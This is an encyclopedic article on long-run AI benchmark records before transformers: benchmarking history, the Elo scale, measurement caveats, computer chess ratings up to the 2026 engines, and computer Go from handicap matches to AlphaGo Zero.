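# Long-run performance trends on AI benchmarks before transformers

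## What the long-run records measure and how to read them

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed task with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can use it to compare systems. A record series plots the best score on a benchmark over time. Some of these series go back decades. A chess program first entered a human tournament in about 1967, the US military's research agency began scoring speech recognizers against one another in the late 1980s, and contests in recognizing objects in photographs followed in the 2000s. Before large language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots, much of the hard evidence about how fast AI was improving came from such series. People used them to argue over whether progress came smoothly or in jumps, and how much of it came from faster computers.

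Most of the series began before the methods that now dominate the field. Those methods rely on neural networks, which are programs built from many simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Neural networks date from the 1940s, and backpropagation, still the standard way of calculating those adjustments, caught on after 1986. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units, where each layer processes the output of the previous one. It became dominant in several fields after about 2012. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) singles out the ImageNet image contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, as the main showcase for deep learning.

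Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets it weigh every word of a passage against every other word, and during training it can process all the words at once instead of one after another. From 2018, developers first trained transformers on large amounts of text and then applied them to particular tasks. These pretrained transformers developed into large language models, and the period that the older records cover ends with their arrival.

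### Why a few fields have long records

Computer buyers used benchmarks before AI researchers did. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts how they ran the same program on several machines to decide which to buy. In machine learning, where programs learn from examples, a benchmark has four parts, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025): a problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public ranking. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the rule that "anything goes on the training set." Only results on the test set count toward the ranking.

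Chess didn't need shared test material or automatic metrics, because chess federations already rated human players and program builders wanted to beat the best of them. The records for speech recognition and machine translation came out of a funding crisis, which Liberman describes in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation. Three years later Pierce published a letter comparing speech researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and most American work on general speech recognition stopped too. When Charles Wayne started a new speech program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 1986, he had to convince skeptics that the money would produce real results. So he gave every group the same task, the same training and test material,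 and an automatic metric fixed in advance.

Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method produced proof of gradual progress, which Liberman credits with sustaining funding through decades without a killer application. Other parts of machine learning adopted the same method. Around the same time, David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of shared datasets online, and computer vision researchers later ran their contests the same way.

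This history is a reason to be a little wary of the records. Long series exist where someone had a reason to keep measuring, and a field is more likely to get funding to repeat a test if it has shown steady gains on it. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, adds that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when the measure guides the work. For example, a falling error rate on one kind of recording is easier to document than the range of rooms, accents and microphones a speech recognizer can handle.

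### The Elo scale

Ratings in chess and Go need more explanation than a percentage does. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, worked out his system for the US Chess Federation around 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. At its heart, as Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains, is one idea: a given gap in rating corresponds to a given expected share of the points. In the usual modern form,

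expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is a player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50% each. A lead of 50 points gives about 57%, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 gives about 99%.

A player's rating changes when results differ from the formula's prediction. If a player faces ten opponents rated 200 points lower, the formula predicts a score of 7.6. If the player scores only 6, the rating falls by the shortfall of 1.6 times a constant. FIDE sets that constant at 10 for top players, so the loss is 16 rating points.

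Only the gap d enters the formula, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating changes no predictions. Elo therefore has no natural zero, and a rating of 2400 has meaning only within the rating pool, the group of players who produced it by playing one another. Ratings within a pool can also drift over time. Young players typically enter with low ratings, improve, and take points from opponents whose play has not changed. When they retire, they take more points out than they brought in, so ratings across the pool fall unless administrators add points back. On *US Chess Ratings*, Mark Glickman, who invented a rival rating system, reports that the ratings of American players aged 35 to 45, arguably a stable group, declined over the 1990s, which he reads as possible evidence of deflation. Regan considers it proven that FIDE and American ratings have drifted relative to each other, but considers the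 popular suspicion of rating inflation unproven.

Computer pools have a cruder version of the same problem. At the start of 2012, the top programs on one well-known list all lost around 200 points. The programs themselves had not become worse, and Grace infers that the people running the list had changed their method.

Games between people and machines could link the human and computer rating pools, but there are few of them. Regan estimates that notable matches under standard tournament conditions produced a total in the low hundreds over forty years, with at most a dozen games for any major version of a machine. A rating estimated from a dozen decisive games between equal players has a standard error of about 100 points from chance alone. Early ratings of chess programs should therefore be read with wide error bars, even when the published numbers look precise.

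### How the choice of scale bends the curve

Suppose a speech recognizer's error rate falls from 30% to 25%, and some years later a better one brings it from 10% to 5%. Both steps are five percentage points, but the first removes one error in six and the second removes half of them, so a person correcting transcripts would notice the second far more. Accuracy can also be converted into Elo-style points by inverting the Elo formula, which makes the first step worth about 44 points and the second about 130.

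The choice of scale can change how a whole series looks. If errors on a benchmark halve every four years, from 40% to 20% to 10% to 5%, the gains on an ordinary chart shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5, and progress seems to be slowing. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same numbers fall on a straight line. Grace even writes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

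Chess is a cleaner case because the effect of a single change can be measured on several scales. Doubling a program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine in the time allowed, but it adds much less to how far ahead the program can look, because the possible continuations multiply with every move. Grace cites an estimate that searching one level deeper, meaning one more move by one side, takes about six times the speed. Doubling the speed therefore adds roughly 0.4 of a level.

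A long-standing rule of thumb on forums is that doubling computing power adds about 60 Elo points to a program's playing strength. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. The programs also differed in software, so some of that gain may come from better methods.

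Ten doublings in speed then give about 1,000 times as many positions, almost four extra levels of search depth, and 600 to 730 Elo points. If hardware speed doubles at regular intervals, a chart of positions searched curves steeply upward, while charts of the same machine's depth and Elo rise in roughly straight lines. The Elo line is less straight at greater depths. When Belle's programmer played versions of that program against each other at different depths, each extra level consistently added about 200 points, but a follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond depth seven.

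The right scale depends on the purpose. Relative error suits a user who has to fix the machine's mistakes. But it misleads at low error rates if some of the test's own answers are wrong, because those answers can stop the measured error from halving regardless of how good the systems are. It is safest to look at a series in both points and ratios before calling it fast or slow.

### Kinds of evidence and their weak points

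The records also differ in how people produced them, and this matters at least as much as the scale.

| Kind of evidence | Where the number comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating pool | Wins, draws and losses against other rated players | The scale floats, and faster hardware raises a rating just as better software does |
| Controlled re-run | Old and new programs on the same machine, or one program on different machines | Few old programs survive in working order, and their authors tuned them for the hardware of their day |
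| Computed bound | A calculation of how much a perfect opponent could win | Feasible only for games small enough to calculate, and silent about results against ordinary opponents |
| Sealed test set | Scores on data that organizers keep from the builders | Builders learn from each round of scores, and the data may not resemble the data in actual use |
| Simulator | Scores inside a video game or other artificial world | Programs can exploit quirks of the simulation, and small changes in the rules of play shift the scores |
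| Road trial | Distances and failures on real roads | Companies choose their own routes and weather, so their figures are hard to compare |
| Survey | Results that someone gathers from many fields | The compiler chooses what to include |

Much of the long-run record in speech, translation and vision comes from sealed test sets. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions that together justify treating a test score as an estimate of performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the systems, the items are drawn independently from the same source, and there are enough of them. Repeated use of a test weakens the first condition. A team that keeps adjusting its system after seeing its score gradually fits the system to the test, even if nobody looks at the answers. This can widen the margin of error considerably, though it doesn't always ruin the estimate. Even when all three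 conditions hold, the score covers only new cases from the same source, so a low error rate on telephone calls is weak evidence about dictation in a noisy kitchen.

Surveys have a different problem, because someone who wants to illustrate rapid progress will naturally pick, in hindsight, problems that turned out to be solvable. Grace therefore advises trusting contests over retrospective comparisons, and found markedly faster progress on logic puzzles chosen after the fact than in the regular competitions for puzzle-solving programs.

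### Saturation and human baselines

A record series usually ends in saturation, when scores get so near the top of the scale that the benchmark no longer separates systems. The standard example is MNIST, a test of handwritten digits. The best methods now read about 99.87% of its digits correctly, making 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. A method that makes 17 mistakes might be just as good, since a gap that small is within ordinary sampling error.

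*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the apparent ceiling. If they are indistinguishable but further below the ceiling, the term is stagnation, and a new method may raise scores again. A flat stretch in an old series can be either, and it is often hard to tell which while it lasts. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed it more often.

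Games stay useful as benchmarks for longer because the opponents improve along with the programs. But Regan suggests that chess ratings may still have a ceiling. If a program could draw one game in five against any opponent, a perfect player would score 90% against it. Under the Elo formula, playing that program could never raise the perfect player's rating more than about 380 points above the program's.

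Saturation differs from reaching human level, though the two are easily confused. A human baseline is the score that people achieve on the same benchmark, and a benchmark can still distinguish between systems that have passed it. Chess ratings, for example, kept separating programs long after the best ones had overtaken every human player. Chess has an unusually good baseline because its rating list runs from novices to the world champion. For most other benchmarks, someone has to recruit people to take the test, and the baseline depends on who they are, how much they practice and how hard they try. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation partly because many are missing or inconsistently measured.

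The comparison can also overstate the machine's ability. Hardt warns that systems can learn to exploit accidents of a dataset, and that the resulting scores are especially deceptive in comparisons between humans and machines. An image recognizer may have trained on a million photographs from the same source as the test, with the same quirks, while the human volunteer has had no such training. If the two then score the same, the person may still be much better on photographs from other sources.

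## Computer chess ratings since the 1950s

Chess has one of the longest performance records in AI. It begins in 1957 with a program at beginner level and runs to the chess engines of 2026, which are far stronger than any human player. For most of that time, the best rating rose by roughly 40 or 50 Elo points a year. But the record combines several rating pools. The earliest ratings are based on very few games, and the latest don't include any games against humans.

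### How an engine chooses a move

Regan divides a chess engine into three parts, which generate the legal moves, evaluate positions and search ahead. The evaluation part scores a position, usually in hundredths of a pawn. In a traditional engine, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The engine then adds or subtracts smaller amounts for factors such as advanced pawns, the number of squares the pieces can reach, and the safety of the king.

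That sum is crude on its own. If White's queen has just taken a protected pawn, the sum puts White a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Searching one move further corrects the error. Search makes up for much that the evaluation leaves out, which is why engines play better when they search deeper. They also follow captures and checks past the normal depth until the position is quiet.

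To choose a move, the engine evaluates the positions at the end of its search and works backward, taking the highest available value at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's. The number of positions makes this difficult. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and with 35 at every turn, a search eight levels deep (four moves by each side) ends in about 2.25 trillion positions.

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as a full search with far less work. Suppose the engine has found that one move secures a value of 3. If it then finds that the opponent has a reply to a second move that holds the value to 2, it can drop the second move, because the opponent's other replies could only make that move worse. In the best case, when the engine tries the strongest moves first, the eight-level search shrinks to about the square root of its full size, or 1.5 million positions. Each further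 level then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35.

Later shortcuts no longer guaranteed the same answer as a full search. Late move reductions search the less promising moves to a smaller depth. Null-move pruning drops a line if one side could skip a turn and still be far enough ahead. Regan credits such methods with bringing the multiplier, the factor by which work grows with each extra level of depth, below 2. A machine ten times faster gains about 1.3 levels at a multiplier of 6 and 3.3 levels at a multiplier of 2, although the thinner search can overlook more at each level.

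### From beginner to world champion

The first complete chess program, Bernstein's, dates from 1957. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, but AI Impacts could not find a source for his figure (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). A chart by L. Stephen Coles shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, before anyone had published a program for the full game. The ratings given for the 1950s are therefore guesswork. Mac Hack, from the mid-1960s, had a rating of around 1500.

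In 1968 David Levy, an International Master who later had a rating of 2380, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 scored only 1.5 points against him. Progress then sped up. In the early 1980s, Cray Blitz and Belle earned the first provisional ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a master. In 1988 Hans Berliner's HiTech, built at Carnegie Mellon, became the first machine to pass 2400. Feng-hsiung Hsu and others at the same university separately built Deep Thought, which was the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regulation game and reached a rating of 2552.

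The two groups then disagreed about what deeper search would achieve. After playing programs against themselves at different depths, Berliner and colleagues concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level "in any foreseeable time". Hsu's group projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 levels and followed critical lines beyond 30.

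Hsu's figure is close to a linear extrapolation. One of Moravec's charts puts the improved Deep Thought II near 2700 at a search depth of 11 levels. At Belle's early rate of 200 points per level, the rating would reach about 3300 at 14 levels and 3500 at 15. But Belle gained less per level at greater depths.

Deep Blue, the successor that Hsu's group built at IBM, lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. Moravec's chart shows it searching 13 levels with a rating of 2700 to 2750, whereas a gain of 200 points per level would have implied at least 3000. Berliner's group was too pessimistic about the championship, but its claim was only about search depth. Deep Blue's designers also worked on the program's evaluation, so the match was not a clean test of that claim.

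Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 was too narrow to show that it was the stronger player overall. Its score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, which is smaller than the chance error on six games. Over the 1996 and 1997 matches combined, Kasparov scored 6½ points and Deep Blue 5½, although IBM had heavily upgraded the machine between the two.

### Ratings from the moves themselves

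With so few games, researchers looked for ways to get more information from each one. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec gave people and programs the same 24 positions and counted the correct moves. Human scores ranged from 2 to 21 and rose with the players' ratings. The programs' scores also broadly matched their estimated ratings, such as Belle's 2150.

Regan and his colleagues took the idea much further. They used a strong engine, Rybka 3, to evaluate essentially every legal move in thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700. They then modeled how often, and how badly, players at each rating depart from the best move. Running the model in reverse gives a rating for any set of moves, regardless of the game's result. The table shows some of Regan's figures, with margins of two standard errors.

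| Year | Machine and event | Machine's rating from its moves | Opponents' rating from their moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 against Levy | 2120 ± 490 | 2280 ± 415 |
| 1983 | Belle, US Open | 2180 ± 300 | 2175 ± 320 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, Long Beach | 2780 ± 230 | 2400 ± 265 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
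| 2006 | Deep Fritz against Vladimir Kramnik | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz on a phone, Mercosur | 2905 ± 165 | 2250 ± 265 |
| 2015 | Jonny, World Computer Chess Championship | 2970 ± 110 | 3035 ± 50 |

Regan reads the full set as showing steady progress and as evidence that the early rating estimates were basically right. The second conclusion is weak because Belle's interval runs from 1880 to 2480, from a good club player almost to a grandmaster. Kasparov's moves in the 1997 match rated well below his usual 2800 or so, so an off week may have helped Deep Blue, but the error margins are wide enough that he may have played at normal strength.

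The ratings also flatten after about 2005, and the method is a likely cause. It measures how closely a player's moves match Rybka 3's evaluations, so it can't fully measure the advantage of engines stronger than Rybka 3. Regan expects it to lose resolution somewhere below 3100.

### The Swedish list and the slope of the curve

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept the most consistent record from the 1980s onward. Its members played programs against one another and published the ratings. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives the pace as 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour, which is close to the pace of serious human games. Each entry is a program on a particular computer, so the same program can have two ratings. When the testers bought faster computers, they kept the scale continuous by playing the new machines against the old. By May 2023 the list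 was based on 162,991 games by 435 computers, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

The testers also wanted their ratings to match human ratings, so they corrected them repeatedly. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six reductions between 1985 and 1989, the largest about 70 points, and another of 100 points in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with humans. The seven reductions total about 280 points.

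Those corrections affect the estimated date when computers overtook the best human players. AI Impacts chooses 2006, when the desktop engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, above Kasparov's record of 2851. At a gain of 50 points a year, a 100-point error in aligning the list with human ratings would move the date by two years. Match results support a date around 2006. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Kramnik in 2002 and beat him 4–2 in 2006, and the computer Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005.

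Estimates of the long-run slope differ by source:

- **About 40 points a year since 1960.** Coles calculated this in 1994 from his chart.
- **About 50 a year from 1985 to 2007.** Grace took this from the year-end leaders of the Swedish list and found the rise fairly smooth.
- **37.6 a year from 1957 to 2019.** Thompson and colleagues assembled a history running from Bernstein's program to Komodo 13.1, at 3547, using computer championships from 2006 on.

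These estimates agree more closely than the quality of their data would suggest. If Bernstein's program really was at 800, a straight line from there to Komodo 13.1 would rise 44 points a year, not 37.6. The Swedish slope could be about 10 points a year higher if the yearly leaders' ratings come from the lists as first published, because later reductions would then have lowered the measured rise. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) calls the climb from Mac Hack to Deep Rybka 3, at about 3200, "strikingly linear". A rise of about 40 points a year is therefore a fair summary, and faster hardware contributed a good part of it.

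### The jump of 2008

In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 300 points. A new engine, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead, and at the same time the testers had moved from a single-core 1.2 GHz computer to a four-core 2.4 GHz one with a 64-bit operating system.

The testers ran the new engine on both computers, so we can separate the gains from software and hardware. In the September 2008 list, printed in ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, the earlier Rybka 2.3.1 had a rating of 2925 on the old computer. Deep Rybka 3 had 3066 on the same computer, a gain of 141 points from software, and 3227 on the new one, a further 161 from hardware. The new computer added 166 points for Fritz 11 and 130 for Deep Shredder 11.

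The even split is uncertain because Deep Rybka 3 had played just 190 games on the old machine, which left a margin of about 50 points either way. The software gain could plausibly lie anywhere from 85 to almost 200 points. Testers founded two newer lists in 2005, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT). Ratings on both jumped in 2008 without a change of hardware, as Grace points out, so some of the gain certainly came from software. But Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, put the new Rybka only about 80 points above the previous version on CEGT's list for long games.

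AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates the jump in the Swedish list to about four years of progress at the earlier rate, well short of the ten years AI Impacts was looking for. The jump was still the largest in the list between 1984 and 2018. Grace, writing in 2013, saw no progress after it. Ratings later began rising again, but more slowly than before the jump. The top rating rose from 3227 in September 2008 to 3610 in May 2023, or about 26 points a year.

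### Neural evaluation and the engines of 2026

In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free engine, replaced its hand-built evaluation with a small neural network. The engine still searches through moves much as before, but the network's weights come from training on example positions instead of a programmer's judgment about what a bishop is worth. They trained version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, using target values from Leela, a larger neural engine. The developers report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

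*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) describes the neural engines of autumn 2020 as a large improvement, but the top rating on the Swedish list rose only from 3558 in July 2020 to 3610 almost three years later. At the list's pace of play, even the weaker engines rarely lose, so a better engine wins few games and its rating rises little.

An engine's rating now depends mostly on who tests it. Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, is an example. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, give its ratings in shuffled chess, where the back-row pieces start in random order. De Billoëz (2026), in the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, gives the CCRL ratings for ordinary chess, and Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, gives one from an independent tester.

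| List | Type of game | Rating of Stockfish 17.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL, shuffled chess | Fast, same shuffle for both sides | 4081 |
| Pohl | 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, unbalanced openings | 3857 |
| CCRL, doubly shuffled chess | Fast, a separate shuffle for each side | 3797 |
| CCRL, blitz | Fast, ordinary chess | Almost 3800 |
| CCRL, rapid | Slower, ordinary chess | About 3600 |

An engine's rating also changes with the pool of engines it is rated against. In *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)*, Banks listed Stockfish 18 at 4103 on the shuffled list in February 2026. Its rating was 4093 by September. Pohl's list has Stockfish 19 at 3905, and by late November Pohl (2026) rated a development version at 3920.

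### Draws and the top of the scale

If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most players believe, ratings may have a ceiling. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate among top engines at up to 95%. An engine that draws 95% of its games against another and wins the rest scores 52.5%, a lead of only 17 rating points.

In correspondence chess, where players may generally consult engines, draws became so common at the top that ratings stagnated and no longer distinguished between the best players, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025). The sport's federation commissioned a replacement for Elo in 2021.

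Engine testers spread the ratings out again by starting games from positions that favor one side. In Pohl's test of 27,000 games, 63.4% still ended in draws, and Black won only 40 games. Ratings from such games partly measure how well an engine wins from a better position or avoids losing from a worse one.

An experiment that John Kominek, another tester, reports in De Billoëz's thread shows how badly the rating scale can mislead. He had versions of Stockfish play one another at budgets of up to 262,144 positions per move. Above that limit, each version played only copies of itself with larger or smaller budgets. The ratings of the older versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000 without leveling off, while those of the neural versions 12 to 15.1 leveled off near 3600, even though version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 at equal budgets. Kominek found that the neural versions could always draw a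 certain share of their games, even against copies of themselves with much larger budgets, and this limited the rating gaps between them.

The upper limit on chess ratings is unknown. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) argues for a limit of about 4000, while a reader who had extrapolated draw rates around 2010 preferred a limit of 3700 to 3800. Neither figure means much unless the rating list is specified. The shuffled-chess ratings above 4000 don't refute Friedel's estimate, since they come from a different game and a different rating pool.

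### Why 3900 is not a human rating

*Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a neural chess engine, noted that people and computers had played too few officially rated games against each other to connect their rating scales accurately. Engines have since become much stronger. Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other ratings relative to it. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human equivalent exists.

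Adding a constant to every rating wouldn't fix the scale, because the gaps between engines' ratings differ too. Larry Kaufman, a co-author of Komodo, writes in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that CCRL and CEGT agree near 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He blames the statistical programs used to calculate the two lists. In another thread, *elo ratings in stockfish*, he says that engine ratings generally overstate differences in human terms.

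The human rating scale has also been shifting. After the neural engines arrived, the draw rate in classical human chess rose by about four percentage points. *Technology Shocks* estimates that players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it. If all players improve together by preparing with better engines, their ratings barely move.

Taken literally, a rating of 3905 is 1,023 points above the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The Elo formula would then give Carlsen at his peak one draw and no wins in about 180 games, but no one has tested this in actual play.

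## Computer Go from handicap matches to AlphaGo

In November 1997, six months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go program still needed a head start of 11 stones to beat trainee professionals, most of them in their early teens. Less than 19 years later, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players without a head start. Over the long run, Go programs gained a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. People still disagree about how far AlphaGo departed from the trend.

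In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why the chess method failed

Chess engines relied on deep search and quick evaluation, and neither worked well in Go. Thompson and colleagues point out that after one move by each side, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. Looking four moves ahead means considering almost 17 billion sequences from an empty Go board, compared with about 1.5 million from a typical chess position.

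Evaluating positions was the harder problem. All Go stones are worth the same, so a program can't start from piece values as in chess. A large group may look safe but already be lost because of a weakness that matters only 20 moves later. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who foresaw the difficulty in 1965 when he called the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess".

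Programmers therefore relied on hand-written rules about which moves to consider and which groups were safe, and faster processors did little to improve those rules. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess engines used it to search deeper.

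### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the best players. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board at the start. Professional ranks are about a third of a stone apart.

Handicaps make it possible to measure the strength of very weak programs. Losing every even game shows only that a program is weaker than its opponent, but a program that wins half its games against a 6 dan amateur when given 11 extra stones must be at about 6 kyu.

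The best early record comes from Taiwan's Ing Foundation, which ran an annual computer tournament until about 2000. The winning program then played three strong young players for a series of prizes, each at a smaller handicap than the last. The top prize, for winning without a handicap, was worth over a million US dollars. Nick Wedd's list of matches on computer-go.info gives these results:

| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Opponents | Program's wins |
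|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | Three young 5 dans | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | Three young 5 dans | 0 of 3 |
| 1993 | HandTalk | 15 | Three 12-year-old 3 dans | 1 of 3 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | Three top youth players | 0 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 15 | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 13 | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | 11 | Three young players | 0 of 3 |
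| 1997 | HandTalk | 11 | Three trainee professionals | 2 of 3 |
| 1998–2000 | Three programs | 9 | Trainee professionals | 0 of 9 |

The record stood at 17 stones for four years, fell to 13 in one day in November 1995, reached 11 in 1997 and stayed there for three years. Some of this unevenness comes from the format, since the prize handicaps fell in steps of two stones, programs could try only once a year, and the opponents varied. The 1995 champions were younger than most, and computer-go.info reports that they had only a few minutes to practice against HandTalk.

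Practice against the programs made a big difference. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had studied their habits, beat two of the leading programs in 1998 while giving them 17 and 20 stones. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from that August in which Müller, a 6 dan amateur, gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won by six points. The program won the Ing tournament a few months later.

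From the mid-2000s, programs played on KGS, an online server that ranked them by their results against human users. These ranks are better evidence of strength than handicap matches because they rest on many more games. Zen, a leading Japanese program, reached 3 dan there in 2010 and 6 dan in 2012.

Grace sums up the three decades to 2013 as a gain of about one stone a year, which is slightly too high. The British Go Association puts a program from 1973 at 20 to 25 kyu. The rise from there to 6 dan in 2012 is 25 to 30 ranks in 39 years, or about 0.7 a year. Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s on, using a European scale on which a rank is worth about 100 points. Their average includes AlphaGo, so the rate before AlphaGo was probably lower.

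### Monte Carlo tree search

Faster progress began in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. Unfinished Go games are hard to evaluate, so the program plays random moves from a position until the game is over and easy to score. It records the winner and repeats the process. If Black wins 70% of these playouts, the position is probably good for Black.

Random play is a poor guide on its own, because both sides keep blundering. The tree search directs the effort toward better moves, in rounds of four steps:

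1. Starting from the current position, the program moves through positions it has already stored. At each one it picks a move that has won often or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position it has not stored, it adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the record of every position along the path.

After thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for the first step in 2006. It picks the move with the highest value of

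w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where the program has tried the move n times and won w of those games, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much to explore.

Suppose one move has won 60 of 80 tries and another 11 of 20. With c = 1, the first scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and the second 0.55 + 0.48 = 1.03, so the program tries the second move next. If that move keeps losing, its score soon drops below the first move's. The program chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule, scoring them by the opponent's wins, so the win rates gradually reflect good replies instead of random ones.

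Programs now played better with more processors because they could run more playouts. In August 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat the 8 dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. By March 2012 Zen, running on four PCs, needed only four stones to beat the 9 dan professional Masaki Takemiya.

Progress then slowed again. Wedd's list has no computer win over a professional with a three-stone handicap until March 2016. In October 2015, Zen lost 3–1 in even games to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur.

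### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

That same month, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a match that stayed secret until January. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the team at Google DeepMind added two kinds of neural network to the tree search.

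A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so that the search can concentrate on the plausible ones. The team first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. A value network quickly estimates the chance of winning from a position, which earlier Go programs could not do well. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a playout. Without any search, the networks played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs.

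AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games and no playouts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a single network that was given only the rules and played at random. A search guided by the network chooses better moves than the network does alone, so they trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. This improved the next search, and they repeated the process.

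AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, after 36 hours of training, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, and a later system, MuZero, learned to play without being given the rules.

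The ratings below are approximate figures from a chart by Google DeepMind (2017), except the last, which comes from *Truth From Zero* (2017).

| Program | Notable result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Lost 3–1 to Dickhut, 2014 | About 1900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | About 3100 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | About 3700 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0, May 2017 | About 4800 |
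| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 5185 |

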